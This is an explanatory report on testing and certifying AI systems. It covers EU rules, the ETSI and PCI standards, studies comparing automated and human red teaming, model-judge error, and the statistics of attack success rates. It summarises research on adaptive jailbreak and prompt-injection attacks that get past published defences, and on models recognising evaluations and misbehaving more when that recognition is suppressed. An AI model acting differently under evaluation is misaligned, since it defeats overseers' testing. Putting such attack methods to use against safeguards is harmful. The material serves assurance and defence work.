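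After release, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A developer normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. Researchers the developer hasn't hired can therefore test the model, but the developer still sets the criteria for selecting them.

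The code goes further than NIST's framework on accountability. One way to meet its accountability requirements is to make specific executives responsible for managing systemic risk and have another executive, who must not also run research or product development, monitor it. The code doesn't require any of them to sign the Model Report, which counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require.

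### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

Signing the code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says providers can show compliance with the Act by other appropriate means. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the evaluator rules, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

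Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it has not committed to appointing external evaluators. Outsiders can use the code to judge Meta's practices anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's rules on evaluators with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Signing the code doesn't settle whether a company complies with the Act. The code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A developer that follows the code fully could still have to answer questions about its testing.

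The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office it can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. It can request access to the model's interface or source code, and can appoint independent experts. Those experts must be independent of every AI provider, a stricter requirement than the code's. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

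EU law therefore allows, but does not require, the Commission to investigate a model through an evaluation that the developer neither commissions nor controls. A developer doesn't have to wait for such an evaluation before releasing a model.

### Two routes for high-risk systems

The code covers models, but most buyers deal with systems. The Act treats a system as high-risk in two main situations. The first is when it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, recruitment, exam marking or credit scoring. The second is when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that requires a third-party assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Every high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale.

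Most Annex III systems follow the route called internal control, in which the provider carries out the assessment without an outside party. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring, meets the Act's requirements. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It then checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

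The provider must still test the system before sale, using metrics and thresholds defined in advance, so unlike under NIST's framework, it can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results. The documentation must include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The system must also withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit its weaknesses. Attacking the system is an obvious way to check this, but the Act doesn't require it.

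The other route goes through a notified body, a conformity assessor that a national authority has designated and reported to the Commission:

1. The provider applies with its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system.
2. The notified body assesses that system and examines the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data where it needs them.
3. If the evidence is insufficient, the notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it carries out adequate tests itself.
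4. If other ways of checking prove insufficient, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters.
5. If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. It then audits the provider's quality management system periodically.

A notified body begins with the provider's own evidence and may run no tests of its own if it finds that evidence adequate. Its review is closer to what US bank regulators call validation than to red teaming. Still, a provider with weak tests can't declare them sufficient itself.

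| High-risk system | Permitted route | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment or credit scoring | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Internal control or notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
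| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices or lifts | The route in the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

Biometrics is the only Annex III category in which a provider may need a notified body. The provider of a recruitment tool can do its own assessment and then sell the tool across the EU, although New York City requires an outside bias audit for similar tools. Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body until suitable harmonised standards exist, unless the Commission issues common specifications instead. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the Act, and once they exist, a provider that applies them in full can assess itself.

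The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a regulated product does not in itself require an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. These manufacturers keep that option if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### What the dates leave uncovered

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for AI in products. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators cited delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The Omnibus also moved other deadlines, including by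 giving providers of generative systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated.

A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For software that is updated every few weeks, how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Buyers in 2028 therefore cannot assume that a high-risk product has been through either assessment route.

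### The independence of notified bodies

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, the provider's competitors, and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top management and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not represent companies that do so or offer consultancy that would conflict with their judgement. Notified bodies also need competent staff, procedures to safeguard impartiality and, in most cases, liability insurance.

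These rules address conflicts between assessment and other business, which is one of the remedies in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. A provider still pays for the assessment and can normally choose its notified body, so a commercial tie remains. Public designation is the main check on leniency, because an authority can restrict or withdraw the designation of a body it finds unfit.

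Under the EU's Omnibus, the AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission engages a notified body to act on its behalf. The provider still pays for the assessment but no longer chooses the notified body. Few systems are likely to be assessed this way, because Annex III requires third-party assessment only for some biometric systems, and the first of these two categories excludes product makers' own AI.

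The Omnibus also helps with a likely shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already work under product laws, such as those for medical devices, can assess the AI in those products before they obtain a separate designation under the AI Act. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for that designation. Even during this period, authorities must have checked the bodies' independence and competence against the main requirements of Article 31.

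### Who signs the declaration of conformity

Whichever route it follows, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity for each high-risk system. The declaration identifies the system, states that it meets the Act's requirements, and names any notified body involved. The person who signs it gives their name and function and states on whose behalf they are signing. The provider keeps the declaration available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

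The provider assumes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up the declaration of conformity. The declaration must include a statement that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility", so a certificate from a notified body doesn't transfer that responsibility to the notified body. In ISO/IEC terms, the provider issues a declaration and the notified body issues a certification. A biometric system may need both.

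Under the Act, the company is liable for a breach and can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for failing to meet a provider's main obligations. The Act doesn't make the person who signs personally liable for the system or require them to hold a particular rank. Even so, authorities and customers know who made the statement and in what capacity, which neither NIST's framework nor the code guarantees.

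### ETSI's standard for security testing

The AI Act leaves the details of security testing largely to standards. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European Standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, covers models and systems whatever their risk category. It lists the AI Act only as background reading, and following the standard does not by itself give a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act.

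ETSI requires ("shall") developers to ensure that every model, application or system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. It also requires system operators, the organisations that deploy the product, to test it before deployment, with the developers' support. But it only recommends ("should") that developers and operators "use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". ETSI doesn't define "independent", so a company could reasonably argue that a separate internal team qualifies.

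The duty on operators is unusual. It is useful because a shop that buys a chatbot can't rely solely on the vendor's tests. Connecting the chatbot to the shop's own payment system may create weaknesses that the vendor never saw. In ISO/IEC's terms, the shop's test would be second-party. ETSI also recommends that developers share their findings with operators and treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests.

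The ETSI standard requires systems to be designed to withstand adversarial attacks and developers to analyse threats to them. It also requires testing and recommends that the testing be independent, but it doesn't require anyone to mount an attack. A security assessment could include a penetration test or a structured review of the code, so the tester decides whether to test adversarially.

The AI Act would not require the vendor to produce the sample report, because a refund agent is neither a general-purpose model nor on the high-risk list. For a credit-scoring agent sold from December 2027, the vendor could still do all the testing itself, but it would need a threshold set in advance, a signed test report and a signed declaration of conformity. Under ETSI's standard, the sample report could help the vendor meet its duty to test before release, but the shop would also have to run its own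 tests.

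## Experiments comparing automated and human attack testing

The EU's code of practice accepts automated tools if their results are valid and reproducible, and NIST asks organisations to check whether their metrics work, but neither explains how to determine this. Researchers have since compared automated attacks with human ones, and model judges with human readers. Their results show roughly how far a buyer can rely on an automated report.

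One successful attack proves a weakness, whether a person or a program wrote it. People use success rates to make wider claims, either about attacks nobody has tried yet or about how one product compares with another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates often don't support the comparisons people draw from them.

### Automated and manual attempts on the same challenges

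The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, an online platform where anyone can try to make protected language models reveal a secret or break some other rule. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 of Crucible's challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

The main result compares success rates across user-challenge pairs, each covering everything one person tried on one challenge. Users succeeded in 69.5 per cent of pairs where they used any automation, compared with 47.6 per cent where they worked only by hand. Only 347 of about 6,600 pairs involved automation. Users succeeded in 76.9 per cent of the 160 pairs that were fully automated and 63.1 per cent of the 187 that mixed automated and manual sessions.

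Automated pairs also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 individual challenges, although some of these rates are based on only one or two automated successes.

Users in the study chose whether to automate, which weakens the comparison. People who write a program to attack a model are probably more skilled and determined than people who type a few messages, and readers can't tell from the data how much the program contributed and how much the person did. Mulla and colleagues also point out that few users automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. Automation is therefore concentrated on harder challenges, and the researchers think this may exaggerate its advantage there.

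The researchers also had to infer who was using automation. They combined fixed rules, a trained classifier and labels from two language models, and they acknowledge that this method probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. One rule counted any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated, and another counted any session of ten or fewer as manual. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. Some of automation's advantage may therefore come from making about sixty times as many attempts, though easy repetition is one of the main reasons to use a tool.

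Successful manual attempts were faster than successful automated ones. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, nearly an eightfold difference, though the paper gives it as 5.2. These times run from the first submission to the successful one, including any breaks. Easy challenges that people solved immediately by hand lower the manual median, so the figures aren't evidence that people are faster than programs on hard challenges.

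### A search program against human competitors

Another experiment seems to give the opposite result. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences meant to stop jailbreaks or hidden instructions from taking over a model. They held a prize competition with more than 500 participants and built a search program that repeatedly revised its attacks in response to feedback. The competition and the program had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a particular model, defence and task.

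In each scenario, at least one competitor succeeded. The program succeeded in 69 per cent of them, with up to 800 queries for each. However, this compares one run of the program with many people, often hundreds, and Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs would have done considerably better.

The program's results were closer to those of individual competitors. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two competitors. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

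Both experiments are consistent with an automated attack program that does better than a typical person but worse than the best person or a large crowd. A buyer who reads that "human experts" or "an advanced automated tool" attacked a product would therefore need to know which experts, how many, and how long the experts or the tool spent attacking it.

Nasr and colleagues also found a large difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of the 12 defences, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Even without an added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed-template attack, while the search program succeeded against it in 75 per cent of cases. A clean result from a fixed list of prompts is therefore weak evidence of security. The sample report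 states the number of prompts but not whether the tool changed them in response to the agent's answers.

### Whether the results still hold

Automated attackers have improved since these experiments. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and seven AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The target was an ordinary computer network, so the study bears only indirectly on attacks against AI systems.

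The best agent, a version of the researchers' own system ARTEMIS, came second overall. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, compared with 69 of the professionals' combined 71. The ranking rewarded difficult and serious findings. By the number of valid findings alone, the agent would have come third, behind two people with 13 each. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

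The software around a model also affected the results. ARTEMIS outperformed half the professionals when it used GPT-5, but OpenAI's coding agent Codex outperformed only two with the same model. The model an attack tool uses is therefore a poor guide to how well the tool performs.

The 2026 results are mixed. In security contests on the training platform Hack The Box, teams using AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026). In October, Anthropic's automated system outperformed human participants in 23 of 24 safety tests within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. The system found weaknesses in safety classifiers, models that screen for prohibited content. Anthropic also brought forward a goal it had set for January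 2027.

| Study | Target | Automated result | Human result | Main difficulty in comparing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 30 language-model challenges | 69.5 per cent of pairs solved | 47.6 per cent of pairs solved | Users chose whether to automate |
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 scenarios with AI agents | 69 per cent in one run | 100 per cent together; 75 per cent for the best individual | Many people against a single run |
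| Lin and colleagues | A university network | 9 valid findings by the best agent | 3 to 13 valid findings each | Not an AI system |
| Pogorelec | Security challenges | Faster | Top team solved more | AI-assisted teams also included people |
| Radar Digital | Anthropic's safety tests | Better in 23 of 24 | Worse in 23 of 24 | The developer compared its own system |

The best automated systems now outperform many human specialists at attack testing, and on some tasks nearly all of them. Using both may still be worthwhile, because different methods find different faults.

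*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two automated tools that Google used to look for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, specifically the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. One was a fuzzer, which runs a program on many generated inputs, and the other used a language model. Over six months the language-model tool found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25 per cent. In dedicated experiments, the potential overlap was about 60 per cent. Even at the higher figure, a company that used only one tool and found nothing could still have many vulnerabilities that the other would have found.

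### What a long list of findings contains

Automated tools now produce long reports quickly. The system in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, without anyone writing code for the purpose. About 85 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and the system classified 232 findings as critical.

Those attacks pursued only 68 goals, an average of more than three critical findings per goal, so many findings must have shared a goal. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger number of attacks may be one attack repeated. He reports on research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. For a buyer, the number of distinct weaknesses is usually more useful than the number of successful prompts. If all 60 successes in the sample report exploited one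 badly written refund rule, the vendor might fix them all in an afternoon.

A tool's instructions also affect what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 manual exercises and automated methods and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions, from length to whether they defined harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. They produced 100 attacks from each version and used them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. They kept the attacking model, its method and the model judge the same.

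Attacks succeeded more often when the harm was described either broadly or very specifically than when the description fell in between. Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, while those with explicit definitions of harm had lower ones. The same patterns appeared when the researchers used a frontier model as attacker and target.

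A vendor could therefore rewrite the instructions to its attack tool and, even by accident, lower its reported failure rate without changing the product. Feffer and colleagues argue that testers should disclose these instructions as part of the method, since readers can't interpret the results without them. Their experiment also shows that automated testing still depends on human choices, although readers may not be able to tell from the final report who made them.

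### How often model judges are wrong

The sample report's 3 per cent comes from a model judge, so its accuracy depends on how often that judge is wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere compared the verdicts of four widely used judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack.

On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance on average. Their accuracy also varied with the combination of attack and model. On undisguised harmful requests, one judge was correct about 45 per cent of the time for one model's responses and 58 per cent for another's. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes almost all of them gave the same wrong answer.

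These errors can change conclusions about which attacks work. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate according to the judge had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Most of its apparent successes were responses that the judge had misclassified.

However, the near-chance figure would be misleading if applied to a whole test run. People labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, because labelling the rest would have cost too much. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also means the study can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. The four judges tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

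Still, a reported success rate counts flagged responses. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, although its percentages are the other way round. The counts seem more likely to be right, because the paper also describes fewer responses at each higher level of harm. If so, nearly four in five of the responses the first judge flagged were harmless.

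A smaller check gave a better result. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a defence for models that process speech and sound, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, missing under 2 per cent. It also flagged 43 of the 314 they considered safe, a false-alarm rate of about 14 per cent.

A judge's error rates on one product may not carry over to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail in half of attacks. A judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each could still report failure rates of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other, because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. A buyer comparing the two reports would choose the first product even though both fail equally often.

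Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of shift in real data on exam answers. On a scale of judge quality where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's biology answers and 0.09 for another's. Using a single correction for both models could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The problem was smaller for maths answers.

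### Correcting the sample report's failure rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly passes. The observed failure rate combines real failures that the judge caught with acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged. Rearranging that relation gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

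Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which statisticians developed in the 1970s for medical screening tests. Suppose, as before, that the sample report's judge catches four real failures in five, a sensitivity of 80 per cent. Once false alarms are possible too, the result depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | True failure rate | Real failures in 2,000 attempts | False alarms among the 60 flagged | Real failures missed |
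|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 3.75 per cent | 75 | 0 | 15 |
| 99 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 51 | 19 | 10 |
| 98 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 26 | 39 | 5 |
| 97 per cent | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

With 99 per cent specificity, the calculation is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.02 ÷ 0.79, which is about 2.5 per cent. With 97 per cent, the numerator is zero, because the judge would wrongly flag 3 per cent of the 2,000 responses, or 60, even if the agent never failed. Lowering the judge's specificity by two percentage points therefore reduces the estimate from about 50 real failures to none.

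Small errors matter this much because nearly all the responses are acceptable, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At its published error rate, the judge in *SARSteer* would have flagged about 270 of 2,000 acceptable responses. The vendor's judge flagged only 60 responses in total, so its false-alarm rate on this agent must be lower, and the vendor couldn't use the published error rates for it.

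The vendor would need its own human labels. Lee and colleagues show how to include the uncertainty from those labels, which can be considerable, in the final result. If people labelled 200 responses as acceptable and the judge wrongly flagged two of them, its estimated specificity would be 99 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent interval would run from about 96.4 to 99.7 per cent. The judge might therefore wrongly flag about 3.6 per cent of acceptable responses, which would be a real problem, or only 0.3 per cent, which would not.

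It would be better to start by reading all 60 flagged responses, which would take a person a few hours at most and show how many were real failures. Missed failures are harder to find. In the 99 per cent case, there would be about ten among the 1,940 responses that the judge had passed, so a random sample of 200 would contain only about one.

Lee's team and Fiedler disagree mainly about reusing such labels. Lee's team argues that the correction stays valid on new responses if the judge's errors depend only on whether each response is right or wrong. Fiedler shows that the errors can also depend on which model wrote the response. Fiedler's caution seems better founded for attack testing, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that errors varied with both the model and the attack. A vendor that changes its model or buys a new attack tool should therefore check the judge again.

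### Why a low rate is no guarantee

Even a correct success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts give an attacker a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. At the sample report's rate of 3 per cent, 23 attempts give about an even chance.

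In the Crucible data, only 1.97 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, but 48.8 per cent of user-challenge pairs ended in success. Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than it predicts, while one who keeps repeating a hopeless request will do worse.

A perfect score has the same limitation. If none of 2,000 independent attempts had succeeded, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.15 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one success. This limitation also applies when a certificate such as AIUC-1, which relies on repeated attack tests, reports the number of attempts. For a refund agent, limiting how many times a customer can try, and how much the agent can pay out without approval, may reduce the risk more than lowering the failure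 rate from 3 per cent to 2.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between reports. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that one attack method had succeeded 89 per cent of the time and another 31 per cent. The first figure was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two percentages therefore measured different things, although both were called attack success rates.

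### What another tester would need

For an outsider to check an automated report, the vendor has to keep more than the score. The experiments suggest what to save:

- **The exact version of the agent,** including its model, standing instructions, filters and connections to other software. Some of the models behind Crucible's challenges changed during the study as providers retired the old ones. A vendor that rents its model from another company may face the same problem.
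- **Every prompt and response,** in order, with the actions the agent took. A written claim that the agent "approved the refund" is much weaker evidence than a payment record.
- **The settings,** including those that control how much a model's answers vary. The same prompt can produce a refusal once and a failure the next time, so a second tester should expect a similar rate, not identical answers.
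- **The attack tool's version and instructions,** including the number of attempts allowed for each goal and the rule for stopping.
- **The judge's version, instructions and individual verdicts,** together with any human labels and the definition of a failure that the people used.

Detailed logs matter because researchers can't recover individual results from a summary. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the data saved from earlier studies were insufficient. They found that published definitions of attack success were often ambiguous and the code for calculating it was often missing.

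A second run on the same version can confirm that the vendor reported its results honestly, but not that the prompts were well chosen. If the original test didn't include hidden instructions in attached invoices, an exact repeat would miss them too.

### When the model recognises a test

Even a complete record may not show how a model usually behaves if the model can detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves more carefully during tests will fail less often in them than with real customers.

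Models can often tell test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models as they processed both kinds. A simple classifier that read this activity could tell the two apart in every model. Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it.

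Other experiments tested whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its statements about being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work from 2026 in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely, and an earlier study in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

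However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Another 2026 study, by Nayan and colleagues, found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. A model may therefore have the first without the others.

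Searching a model's written reasoning for words like "test" cannot establish whether the model recognised a test, since it may do so without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that such statements were extremely rare and treats the count as a lower bound for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

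Much of this research concerns whether models choose to misbehave, which is different from whether an attacker can trick them. A refund agent may accept a forged receipt whether or not it suspects a test. But a burst of 2,000 strange messages probably looks unlike normal customer traffic, and a model that notices may become more suspicious of every request. The vendor could reduce this difference by sending some attacks through the ordinary customer channel with realistic orders and names. It could then compare the results with those of attacks it sees after release.

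On this evidence, the sample report gives the vendor good reason to investigate 60 responses, and each one that a person confirms proves a weakness. The report doesn't show that the agent resists 97 per cent of attacks, because nobody has checked the judge and the prompts may not resemble a real attacker's. Human labels, complete logs and a second attack method would make the report much stronger evidence, but it would still be an unsigned first-party test.

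## Payment-card security: scans, penetration tests and AI-assisted assessors

Long before AI chatbots became common, the payment-card industry decided that an automated scan and an attack by a skilled person provide different kinds of evidence, and that businesses handling card data generally need both. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), founded in 2006 by five card networks including Visa and Mastercard, writes the industry's security rules. The networks and the banks that process card payments impose the council's Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) by contract, so a merchant that ignores it risks fines or losing the ability to take cards.

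PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025) has separate requirements for vulnerability scans (11.3) and penetration tests (11.4). A scan uses a program to check machines for known weaknesses, such as out-of-date software, while in a penetration test, a tester tries to break in.

| | Internal scan | External scan | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | Every three months and after significant changes | Every three months and after significant changes | Every 12 months and after significant changes |
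| Who may do it | Qualified staff or outsiders | For the three-monthly scan, a vendor the council has approved | Qualified staff or outsiders |
| What happens to the findings | The company fixes high-risk and critical weaknesses, then scans again | The company fixes whatever prevents a pass, then scans again | The company corrects exploitable weaknesses according to their risk, then tests again |

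The strictest rule about who does the work therefore applies to scanning, which is largely automated. Scanning is standardised enough for the council to test a vendor's product before approving it. That is hard to do for a penetration test, because so much depends on the individual tester, and the council doesn't approve penetration testers. Smaller merchants that leave card handling to a payment company often have fewer duties, and many don't need a penetration test.

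### An independent tester on the payroll

Requirement 11.4.2, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, allows "a qualified internal resource or qualified external third-party" to test the company's systems from the inside, but requires "organizational independence of the tester" in either case. The same rule applies to tests from the outside.

In PCI SSC's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), the phrase means that testers must be organisationally separate from the people who manage the target systems. An outside firm that installed or maintains those systems wouldn't qualify. An employee in a separate security department could, though in ISO/IEC's terms that employee's test is still first-party.

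NIST's MEASURE 1.3 excludes a different group of people, the system's front-line developers, so it is better at excluding people who would be assessing their own past work. An engineer who helped build a payment page and then moved to the security department could not serve as an internal expert under NIST's wording, but might be allowed to test the page under the card rules. The card industry's rule is better at excluding people whom a bad result would embarrass today, such as an administrator who runs the payment servers but never wrote any of the software. NIST's wording might not exclude that administrator.

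A Qualified Security Assessor, an outside professional trained and qualified by the council, usually examines a larger merchant's compliance each year. According to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*, the assessor asks about a tester's certifications, experience, methods and tools, and the tester must have no influence over how the tested systems are configured. The standard doesn't require any particular certificate, so much of this depends on the assessor's judgement.

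Many smaller merchants assess themselves instead, using forms such as PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D Merchant*. An executive signs the form with their name and title, which makes it a declaration in ISO/IEC's sense.

### Why a scan report is not enough

The council's 2015 guidance distinguishes scans from penetration tests by purpose. A scan identifies and ranks weaknesses that could lead to a break-in, while a penetration tester looks for ways to exploit weaknesses and get past the system's defences. Scanning one machine takes seconds or minutes, whereas a penetration test can last days or weeks. The council describes the test as a manual process that may include scans and other automated tools, so a scan can be the first step of a penetration test but can't replace it.

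A scanner might report, for example, that a shop's web server reveals its software version and that a staff login page allows unlimited password guesses. Each may look minor on its own, but a tester could combine them, guess an old administrator's password and reach the card database. A scanner would also be unlikely to notice that the shop lets customers send a refund to somebody else's card, because the flaw is in the design of the refund process rather than in outdated software.

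The standard also sets a minimum scope for penetration tests. The company's documented method must cover the whole boundary of the card-data environment and its critical systems, with tests from inside and outside the network. It must include attacks on applications and networks, account for threats from the past 12 months, and check that any barriers separating card data from other systems work. The company must keep the results for at least a year.

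This method's stated objective is to simulate attacks by a "competent manual attacker". When the council wrote that, "manual" was a reasonable shorthand for the skill of choosing a target, combining weaknesses and adapting to what happened. AI agents can now do all of this. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability.

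An agent's reports may still need checking, even if it has gone beyond a scan and broken into a network. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* describes XBOW, an autonomous testing platform that topped the US ranking on HackerOne in the first half of 2025. Companies use HackerOne to invite outsiders to report weaknesses. XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, of which the companies had confirmed and resolved 130. The others weren't necessarily wrong, since some could have been duplicates or awaiting review, but a company that received all of them would need someone to sort them. These figures are from 2025, and newer agents may well be more accurate.

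### What assessors may leave to AI

The council has addressed AI more directly in the work of assessors, who judge whether a company meets the standard. In PCI SSC's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), it lets them use AI to review documents, software code and logs, draft working papers, transcribe interviews and suggest wording for the final report. It gives examples of what AI should not do:

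- decide whether a company complies with a requirement or with the standard as a whole;
- interpret complex requirements or issues that depend on context;
- authorise the release of findings or a final report;
- carry out inspections or on-site evaluations.

Assessors should tell the client which tasks AI will perform, how people will check its output and how the tool handles data. They should get the client's consent before using AI with client data, and may not train models on that data unless the client has explicitly agreed. They should also tell the client if their use of AI changes significantly during the work.

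The council expects assessor companies to test a tool against known benchmarks and run a pilot before relying on it. They should then compare its output with the raw evidence and with manual assessments. Work papers should be checked by someone with relevant expertise, such as a network engineer for an AI-drawn network diagram. Someone who didn't build the tool should check its accuracy.

If a company uses AI to monitor its own compliance, the assessor can read the underlying records but "cannot rely on the AI's assessment of evidence" and has to take independent samples, examine systems and interview staff. In attack testing, the same rule would mean reading the transcripts, and perhaps repeating some of the attacks, before accepting a model judge's count.

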